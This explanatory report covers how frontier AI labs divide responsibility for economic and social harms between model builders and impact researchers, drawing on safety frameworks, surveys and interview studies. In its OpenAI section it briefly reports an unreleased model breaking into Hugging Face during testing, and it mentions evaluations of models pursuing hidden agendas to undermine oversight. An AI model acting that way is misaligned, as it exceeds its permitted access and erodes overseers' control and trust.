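# How frontier AI developers and impact researchers divide responsibility for AI's economic and social effects

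## Who builds frontier models and who studies their effects

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. More than a billion people now use such models to write, search, program and ask for advice, and some turn to chatbots for company. The models also affect people who don't use them, as employers change whom they hire and campaigns change how they reach voters.

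The people who build frontier models are mostly not the people who study the models' effects. Builders are researchers and engineers at frontier labs who train, tune or ship models. Impact researchers study economic or social effects, and may work inside or outside a lab. This split matters most when a lab decides whether, when and with what safeguards to release a model. Safety testers contribute directly to that decision, but it is much less clear whether economists and social scientists do.

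### From training to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers who specialise in data, hardware and optimisation gather an enormous collection of text, code and images and run it through a neural network on many thousands of chips, adjusting the network until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but will not reliably follow an instruction.

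After a model's initial training, labs tune it in a stage they call post-training. Teams train the model further on examples of good answers, and then on tasks where a grading system rewards success. Much of a model's coding skill comes from this stage, and so does its tone. Alignment researchers also work on this stage, but their aim is to make the model behave as its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an alignment team, an interpretability team that studies how models work internally, and a "Frontier Red Team" that looks at cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

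Then comes testing for dangerous capabilities. Most large labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically;
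- the automation of AI research, together with misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

In each area, the company has set "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before anyone outside Google gets access to a new frontier model, testers measure how close it comes to those levels. After later rounds of post-training, they check whether the new version's capabilities have grown enough to require another full assessment. Alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels provide warning before a model reaches them.

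If a model reaches a level, Google chooses safeguards, which can include more safety training, monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, identity checks on users, and detection of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Staff then estimate the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, an argument others can check that the risk is now acceptable. Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

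Google DeepMind does not name the people in that function. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and objects that the whole scheme relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. None of the levels covers jobs, wages or the economy. Google has other responsibility practices for risks outside the framework, so somebody there may well consider these effects, but the framework itself has no obvious place for an economist to bring worrying findings.

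Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar scope. It covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, and leaves a broader set of risks to the company's wider governance practices. The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve developers with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. That count predates the current version of Google DeepMind's framework, so it is not a reliable guide to what Chinese labs do now.

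Developers' work on a model continues after launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards in training, independent outside testing, and monitoring and action against accounts once the model is in use. Policy staff deal with governments and write the rules on what customers may do.

Economists and social scientists do much of their work at this late stage because they study records of what people do with the model, which tests before launch can't provide. For example, *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), which Google published in July 2026, describes a dataset of 15 million anonymised interactions with the company's AI products. People in 68% of occupations used the tools at work, but in a typical job they used them for only about 21% of the tasks. Fewer than 10% of the work interactions handed over a task completely, and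 over 86% of all interactions had nothing to do with paid work.

### Researchers outside the labs

University economists and social scientists run their own studies, often in places the labs know little about. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University, for example, studied teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot over WhatsApp. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, interviewed him at an event that the company announced in *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026). Statistical agencies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, survey households and employers about jobs and pay. Nonprofit evaluators like METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test what models can do. They concentrate on dangerous capabilities, so they are closer in outlook to a lab's safety testers than to labour economists.

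Each group has different information. A statistical agency can measure how many young people found work last quarter, but it knows little about which of their potential employers had started using a particular model. A lab knows in great detail what people ask its model to do, but almost nothing about whom their employers then hire.

Some recent projects try to connect those who build frontier models with those who study their effects. In June 2026, OpenAI launched an Economic Research Exchange, through which selected outside economists carry out projects with the company (OpenAI, 2026). In October, it released figures on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity, and in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) it invites researchers to match them with other economic indicators. Both projects are useful, but OpenAI chooses what to share and, for the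 Exchange, with whom.

### Four tasks, and three ways of being responsible

Calling a lab "responsible" for AI's effect on jobs may refer to any of four tasks, which call for different people: noticing the effect, measuring it, deciding what to do about the model, and repairing the damage. A careers adviser may be the first to notice that graduates are getting fewer interviews. Measuring the fall takes economists with employment data and, preferably, data on AI use. The lab decides whether to change the model, its price or its release date. Repair, through retraining, unemployment pay or compensation, falls mostly to governments, employers and courts.

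So a lab can do one of these tasks well and neglect another. It might publish excellent measurements but never use them in product decisions, or it might fully intend to act but lack the measurements it needs.

The word "responsible" has a second ambiguity. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish between causing something, having a duty because of one's role, and being legally or morally answerable for the result.

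A person or company can cause an outcome without being its main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about. To be answerable for the outcome and deserve blame, a person or institution must also have had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences reasonably well, and fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. On this account, an AI system cannot meet these conditions because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

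A company can help cause a death without being held criminally liable for it, as happened when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Engineering failures at Uber were among the causes. The safety driver had a duty to step in at the last moment but did not. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division, and the driver pleaded guilty. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that the driver alone carried the criminal liability when people further up the chain had also made decisions that contributed.

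They also write that a sensible duty is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. An engineer's job is badly designed if meeting a deadline means delivering something unsafe. By the same standard, telling a builder to "think about the effect on society" is a poor assignment, because it is vague, the builder has no data on hiring or elections, and it competes with a launch date. These problems are a reason to give the duty to someone better placed rather than drop it.

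### Sudden harm and diffuse harm

Safety frameworks address events like an attack on a power grid, which happens at a specific time, has a culprit, and harms people who know what happened to them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers can simulate such an attack before release by giving the model a mock network and seeing whether it breaks in. If it does, the lab can add safeguards or delay the release, and it is clear how that decision affects the danger.

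Falling entry-level hiring is a diffuse harm, which builds up gradually over many people and decisions without a single identifiable event. Suppose ten thousand firms each hire one fewer junior because a model helps their existing staff get more done. No firm has done anything unusual, nobody has lost a job, and the people who would have been hired never find out. Perhaps a year later the fall appears in official statistics, where it is hard to separate from the effects of interest rates and ordinary economic fluctuations. The model and each employer's decision all contributed to it. Philosophers call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible in such a case the problem of many hands.

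The harm is also hard to measure. Usage records like Google's show what workers ask a model to do, but they don't capture junior workers who were never hired. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines how AI might transform an economy. Summarising the work, Imas expects the impact to show up in wages before employment, so employment figures may be the wrong place to look first. Imas also argues that the large changes may come when AI agents get better at working together, a capability that most benchmarks do not yet track. If this forecast is right, a lab could test every individual skill of a model before release and still have little idea how the model will affect the labour market.

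How quickly a harm would unfold affects how much precaution a lab thinks worthwhile. For models with dangerous powers of manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could greatly help a cyberattack, and less than for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Its reasons include the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" in manipulation and society's ability to defend itself. This is reasonable, since a slow harm leaves time to respond, but that time helps only if somebody is watching and can get the people who control the model to act.

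### Where the impact researchers sit

At Google, the people who build models and many of those who study the economy answer to different executives. Koray Kavukcuoglu has overseen development of the Gemini models since August 2026 and reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, reports to Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Fabien Curto Millet*.

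Google DeepMind also has economists. One of them, Alex Imas, has written with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab and its Chief AGI Scientist, so at least one economist is close to the lab's leadership. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) In September 2026, Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika also became directors of a new DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for Google's researchers and outsiders on what AGI will mean for society, with economic policy among its first subjects. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that the essays it publishes should not be taken as Google's official view. Neither account describes any role for the institute in model releases.

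In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the company's economists call themselves "a small team within an AI lab" whose role is "to proactively measure and inform, but not overclaim". Their intended readers are workers, businesses, policymakers and other researchers, and they do not mention colleagues who decide on releases. The team publishes steadily. For example, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), from 2 December, found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Economist*, lists a post on the team under "Finance", which suggests but does not establish that the finance department manages it. Dean Ball, the company's Head of Strategic Futures, also writes about institutions and society, but *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives only the author's own views.

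Anthropic has gathered its economic and societal researchers into the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that what the institute learns will inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act", but did not set out a procedure for this.

The table covers these three labs as they stood in late 2026.

| Lab | Who studies economic or social effects | Reports to | Say in release decisions |
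|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economic Research team; chief economist Ronnie Chatterji | Unclear; one post on the team appears under "Finance" | None mentioned in the team's account of its role |
| Anthropic | Economic Research and Societal Impacts, both in the Anthropic Institute | Jack Clark, co-founder and Head of Public Benefit; Clark's own superior not disclosed | None mentioned in the institute's launch announcement |
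| Google DeepMind, with Google | DeepMind's economists, including Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics; Google's AI & Economy Research Program | DeepMind's economists: not disclosed. Google's chief economist: Ruth Porat | None mentioned in the safety framework; membership of the approving body not disclosed |

The last column records only formal authority. An economist who writes papers with a founder can presumably get a hearing informally, but that depends on who holds the job and how busy people are. Google DeepMind's testers, by contrast, can point to a written rule that a model over a critical level needs approval before release.

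## What AI researchers say about their own responsibility

Impact researchers without a formal say in releases can still have some influence if the people building the models share their worries. A builder who expects a model to keep young people from getting their first jobs can raise this in a meeting or ask one of the lab's economists to look into it, but probably won't if they think of jobs as another department's subject. Several surveys and interview studies have asked AI researchers and developers how they see their own responsibility for such effects, though few of the respondents work at frontier labs.

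### A survey of 4,260 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team emailed almost 100,000 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. The survey ran for a month from 20 June 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies, from about 4% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate also includes people who started the survey and gave up. Of the respondents analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. The results do not show how many of the 23% were at frontier labs.

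These researchers appear to accept a good deal of responsibility. Two thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible" for what those systems do in the real world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who note that developers of earlier technologies found it easy to pass responsibility for the effects to users.

The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. No single worry dominated, as this selection shows.

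| Main worry | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing employment opportunities |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
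| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Profit-driven development | 3.2% | Companies putting commercial aims before the public interest |
| Irresponsibility | 3.0% | Developers or users avoiding or shifting responsibility |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all problems that arise when other people use the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. A conscientious developer could accept that division, testing a model carefully and reporting the results honestly but leaving its effect on hiring to employers and governments.

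Researchers can hold creators responsible and worry mostly about users without contradiction, just as someone can fear burglars and still blame the locksmith for a bad lock. University researchers may also have read "the people who create AI systems" as meaning large companies, in which case they could agree without accepting any responsibility themselves. "Held responsible" could mean taking the blame afterwards or having a duty to prevent the harm. The survey had no question about which meaning respondents had in mind.

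O'Donovan and colleagues use the phrase cautiously and report evidence against it. Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies to get creators' permission first, or at least let them opt out. People who considered the technology neutral until someone misused it would have less reason to object to how companies make it.

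The 7% for jobs counts only people who put jobs first, not those who ranked jobs second, for example after misinformation. Respondents in firms named jobs slightly more often than those in universities (9% against 7%), so working in industry does not seem to make people less concerned about employment. Respondents in firms were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Respondents answered in mid-2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of office work on their own, and opinions about jobs may have shifted since.

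The worries about misuse were also vague. Ananya Karanam, who read thousands of the answers and did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a particular use or said who would be behind it. This is a weakness in any division of moral labour, because if researchers expect someone else to deal with misuse but can't say what it would look like, they give that person little guidance.

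### What lab staff say they discuss

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at a frontier lab, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered AI that does AI research, particularly the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a better successor, faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

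In 18 of the 25 transcripts, participants described automated AI research as what the study calls a "meta risk", one that would make all the other risks of AI worse. In six, participants worried that people would lose their jobs or their relevance. Field and colleagues illustrate this second worry with a quote from a professor who expected companies to need fewer AI researchers.

One interview question asked about risks from automated AI research "or ways in which you see [it] significantly amplifying other risks", which practically suggests the idea of a meta risk. None of the 14 core questions mentioned employment, so six people raising it might even be a lot. The interviews therefore don't show that these researchers care three times as much about runaway AI as about jobs.

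The choice of participants skewed the results in the same direction. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through research workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 did not take part. The first author worked out the categories alone, and no second reader checked them. The two counts combine all 25 participants, so they do not show how many lab staff raised either worry.

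In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that regulators and other institutions would fall behind. So participants did raise the effects on institutions, at least as a problem of speed.

In the interviews, all the participants at frontier labs said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that leaders knew about the worries about this, raised them unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said the discussions were "encouraged by the top", and that academics feared losing funding if they brought the subject up. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it at all.

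Leaders can evidently make a speculative problem part of ordinary conversation at a lab. It is unclear whether they do the same for wages or elections, because Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether their coworkers talked about automated AI research, but not what else they talked about. The labs may discuss jobs just as actively.

One participant, a startup founder, thought many researchers were mainly concerned with superintelligence, while their employers had to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. If so, an outsider who knew only the researchers' worries would understand only part of what drives a release.

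Lab staff can sound much more alarmed about extinction than the survey's 3.4% suggests. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). But Hubinger works on safety, and was joining a public discussion that began when a researcher resigned over it. The two figures also measure different things, since a person could give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. In the London survey, even among people who thought human-level AI was inevitable, only about 5% put existential risk or alignment first.

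### An insider's account: David Duvenaud

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has given a rare first-hand account of responsibility for AI's effects on jobs. He led Anthropic's alignment evaluation team in 2023 and 2024. The team's task was to test whether the company's AI could pursue hidden agendas, for instance by undermining human oversight, and did not include employment.

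On 9 March 2026, Duvenaud warned a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that AI could compete with people in almost all important white-collar roles within roughly five to ten years, and that workers would then lose their bargaining power for good (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative member, asked what people in the industry were saying behind the scenes about jobs. Duvenaud recalled asking engineers and others "at the company" what they would do once they had succeeded and no longer had jobs. Some said they would be clicking "accept suggestion" all day, and others looked forward to a much-needed holiday. Duvenaud said that "no one has really thought this through" and that these conversations had been radicalising.

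These answers may have been jokes. People often joke when a colleague asks a gloomy question, and this one was about their own future, not what they owed anyone else. Duvenaud did not say how many people answered or when, though the conversations presumably took place at Anthropic in 2023 or 2024. Someone who expects nearly everyone to become unemployable is also likely to find a light-hearted answer inadequate.

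The rest of the testimony suggests that AI developers take labour displacement seriously but don't know how society should deal with it. Duvenaud told the committee that many former students now work at the large AI companies and believe this is probably their last chance to have a real job. He had spent several years asking people in labs, research institutes and other disciplines how society could keep serving human interests once people could no longer compete with machines, and nobody had a coherent answer. Lab leaders admit this in public. Duvenaud cited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who, when asked how people would survive economically, said that he did not know and neither did anyone else.

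An engineer in that position is worried but has no obvious way to help. Earlier work in machine learning offers little preparation for the problem, and the solution, if there is one, lies largely with governments.

### How a harm becomes someone else's job

Interview studies outside the frontier labs explain in more detail why developers who see a harm still leave it to others. One cause is a standard programming practice, dating from the 1970s, of dividing large systems into self-contained modules. A person using a module needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works inside. This makes it much easier to divide the work and reuse what others have built.

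Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that modularity narrows what developers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was the job of someone else, usually outside their own team.

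Whom the participants had in mind depended on their own position. An academic who had developed a general method for improving models saw almost endless uses for it, and no dangers beyond those of machine learning in general. Another participant drew a comparison with a maker of pipe-making equipment, asking how the maker could have stopped a customer from using the pipes for gun barrels.

An engineer building translation demonstrations from open-source components did not take full responsibility for the components, which other people had written, and thought the client who put the service into use had final responsibility for biased translations. A technical lead who worked closer to the users, at a virtual-reality company with defence clients, was relieved that programme managers stood between the engineers and the customers.

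The academic could not know every use of the method, and the client did choose to launch the service. But a client who buys a translation system may know nothing about how its makers trained it, and may assume they checked it for bias.

Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that the difficulty is largely a lack of knowledge. To judge whether a system will do harm, a person needs to know where the data came from and what people will do with the result. Modular work spreads that knowledge among people who may never meet, and it is hard to feel responsible for things one can't see. Ethics questionnaires don't solve this. One interviewee had to answer questions about data storage that only the IT department could have answered.

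Some of the reasons were more organizational or commercial than technical. One participant had no time set aside for responsible AI and no instruction from above to consider it, so it was "not part of the work". Others said their company was too busy growing, or feared that ethical questions would put off customers. Managers could address the first problem fairly quickly by giving people time for this work.

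Widder and Nafus's argument probably applies to frontier labs to some extent, but that is an extrapolation, because they were mainly interested in companies other than the giants that build and run their own products. A lab that trains a model and offers it in its own chatbot has a much shorter supply chain, and someone there should be able to see all of it. But labs also sell access to their models to other businesses, whose customers they never meet. Within a lab, too, pretraining, post-training and safety testing are separate specialisms, and the economists may work in another part of the company. Researchers still rely on Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), for example, repeats their finding that people take responsibility only for the parts under their direct control.

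Researchers can also fail to take responsibility at any stage of a project. In a German study published in 2023, 21 people doing basic AI research, from doctoral students to professors, discussed their responsibilities in seven focus groups. Asked about the best possible outcome of their projects, the researchers tended to describe a better model or an easier experiment, and seldom an effect on society. Early in a project, they thought it was too soon to know the consequences. After publication, they thought the work was in the hands of companies and governments they could not control. If both are true, researchers can never do anything about the consequences.

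One professor in the groups said restraint would be useless, because if 99 scientists out of 100 declined to do something harmful, the last one would do it. Participants mostly recognised the duties of a good scientist, such as running experiments properly and sharing results openly. The interviewers were their colleagues, and doctoral students sat with their own professors, which may have made people cautious. Basic researchers also have a better excuse than most developers, because their work may take decades to reach the public, whereas a frontier model can have millions of users within days.

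### Blaming the data, the client or the supplier

Two studies from August 2026 found similar habits among people who work with AI commercially. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Thirteen people took part both times. The participants came from attendee lists for LinkedIn events on AI and included managers, data scientists and a salesperson.

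Most agreed that AI was already having large effects on society, but they found it hard to say who should answer for the bad ones. In 2021 the salesperson, whom the study calls Simon, said that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody understood or was accountable for the whole process. In 2023 he said that a computer was only as biased as the data people put into it. Blaming the data was the most common answer overall, though it overlooks the responsibility of the people who chose the data. Simon's two answers suggest that people may not have settled views on this, and that a survey would record whichever view came to mind.

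Anthis and colleagues also asked about trade-offs, such as the one between a system's accuracy and its fairness. Some participants said there were none. Those who agreed that trade-offs exist consistently thought other people and institutions should make the choice. Even a senior specialist in AI policy described the job as setting out the options for someone else to decide. A manager expected companies to bring in people from outside the field to make these decisions.

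Frontier labs have hired some economists and social scientists, but the economists at OpenAI, for example, describe their role as measuring and informing. If developers think these researchers are making the difficult choices, while the researchers think they are supplying evidence to the developers, each group may be waiting for the other to decide.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) draw on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews they had conducted for a wider project on accountability. They list 20 conditions that make it harder to hold anyone accountable for what an AI system does. One engineer illustrated a familiar one by comparing AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames a supplier for a faulty part.

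Two of the others matter more for frontier labs. The first, "criteria disengagement", means that ethical guidelines and professional standards exist but the people building the systems have never come across them. Nguyen and colleagues found 20 passages about this in the interviews and none in the academic papers. Such counts do not measure how common a problem is, and one team member coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the results. Still, the gap suggests that academics who write about accountability have overlooked a problem that practitioners find ordinary.

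The second is "nominal responsibility", where a person is formally responsible for something but has no authority to change it. It is based on only three passages from the interviews and three from the papers. An impact researcher whose job title covers all of society but who cannot affect a launch would be an example.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that conditions like these make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. This is convincing for an AI agent, which nobody can fine or imprison, but less so for engineers who haven't heard of a professional standard, since their employer could tell them about it.

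### Developers who did step in

Some interviewees in these studies did take responsibility. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed worked for a firm that used cameras to automate quality control. A client wanted to track garment workers' movements. The engineer watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record a short rest as doing nothing. The team kept delaying the project until the client went away. In the interviews by Anthis and colleagues, a participant called Erik blocked a government project to automate decisions about university scholarships, even though the company stood to gain from it. Another, Manish, argued that developers could not ignore the problem and blame the data.

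Several others wanted more involvement than their employers gave them. One found out through an announcement that the company's leaders had cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds. This participant agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to take part in it. Another wanted the company to tell its engineers where their software ended up and what it was used for.

These cases support the explanation based on knowledge. The engineer at the camera firm had seen the workers, and Widder and Nafus suggest that nobody else on the team may have looked at the footage. At least some developers act when they can see who will suffer, even without a formal procedure.

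A diffuse harm, such as graduates going unhired at ten thousand firms, leaves no such footage for people at a lab to come across. For builders to notice it, somebody has to piece it together from employment statistics and records of AI use and show it to them. So the less a harm resembles the garment workers' case, the more the builders depend on impact researchers to make them aware of it.

### What nobody has measured

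No large survey covers only frontier-lab staff. The London survey is large but groups any lab staff with everyone else in industry. Field and colleagues spoke to seven current lab employees, but about a different subject. The other studies recruited academics, professionals on LinkedIn, and engineers at many kinds of companies.

Generalizing from these groups would be risky. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers with a strong belief in advanced AI tend to leave universities for the labs. If so, lab staff differ from the academics who make up most of the big survey, perhaps most in their expectations of AI's economic effects. O'Donovan and colleagues fear that such differences will become harder to study as more research moves into companies with reasons for secrecy.

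Hubinger and Duvenaud, the two lab researchers who speak most plainly on this subject, both come from safety work. People who train and tune models may see things differently, and a useful survey would report their answers separately. It would also need to divide "responsible" into specific duties, because asking whether creators should answer for real-world impacts encourages people to say yes. Builders might give three different answers if asked who should notice a fall in hiring, who should measure it, and who should hold back a model because of it.

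The existing studies record what AI researchers think and include only a few anecdotes about what they did. Nobody has published data on how often developers at frontier labs raised concerns about jobs or elections with colleagues who study those issues, or on what happened next.

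## OpenAI's risk framework and the removal of persuasion in 2025

A developer's concerns about jobs or elections may not affect a release. Safety frameworks turn some concerns into rules, so it matters which risks they include. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The second version dropped persuasion, the listed risk most directly concerned with society, and adopted five criteria that would also exclude many slow economic harms.

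### From a threat to a release decision

A safety framework starts from threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI system to do serious harm or how the system could do it by itself. One threat in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a person with basic scientific training could make a known biological weapon with a model's help.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each threat. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. Testers assess how close a model comes to these thresholds. Their biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include practical problems such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the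 model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. If the results leave doubt, experts can investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. A model over the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptably low.

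OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with a model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

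Besides Astra, another unreleased OpenAI model had raised concern by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to both events. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

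A lab can therefore lose weeks of training and a lot of computing power because of a risk on the list, while a risk off the list triggers none of this, however seriously individual employees take it. Even a listed risk may not get enough attention. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity, but had no monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

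### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews test results and proposed safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can review decisions through a committee and reverse them, and it is the only body that can overrule the chief executive.

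The advisory group may seek opinions from outside specialists, and OpenAI gives biological risk as an example. The group could presumably ask an economist too. But its job in each release is to assess the risks the framework tracks, so evidence about hiring would have no obvious bearing on its recommendation. To add effects on jobs to those risks, someone would need to propose a change to the framework, which the advisory group would review and leadership would decide on.

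In 2023, OpenAI gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two accounts agree that senior staff now have separate responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. These are the three areas that the framework now tracks, and it is unclear who would look for a danger outside them.

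### Persuasion in the first version

In the first version of its risk framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; models that act autonomously; and persuasion. It graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders, because it reasoned that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

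| Level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, as such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

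OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower in every category. This rule would have required the company to hold back a model that could swing a national election. But it is hard to imagine a laboratory test that would show a model to be as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

The first version did not track employment either. Of the risks it did track, persuasion was the closest to a social effect. That version also included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet categorized, which might in principle have added a new social harm to the list.

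### The five criteria

Version 2 reduced the list to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
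3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

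If a capability does not meet the criteria for tracking, OpenAI can still make it a "Research Category", which commits the company to studying the threat and developing better tests. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, partly because so much of the necessary knowledge is classified, but it did not include persuasion.

### OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion

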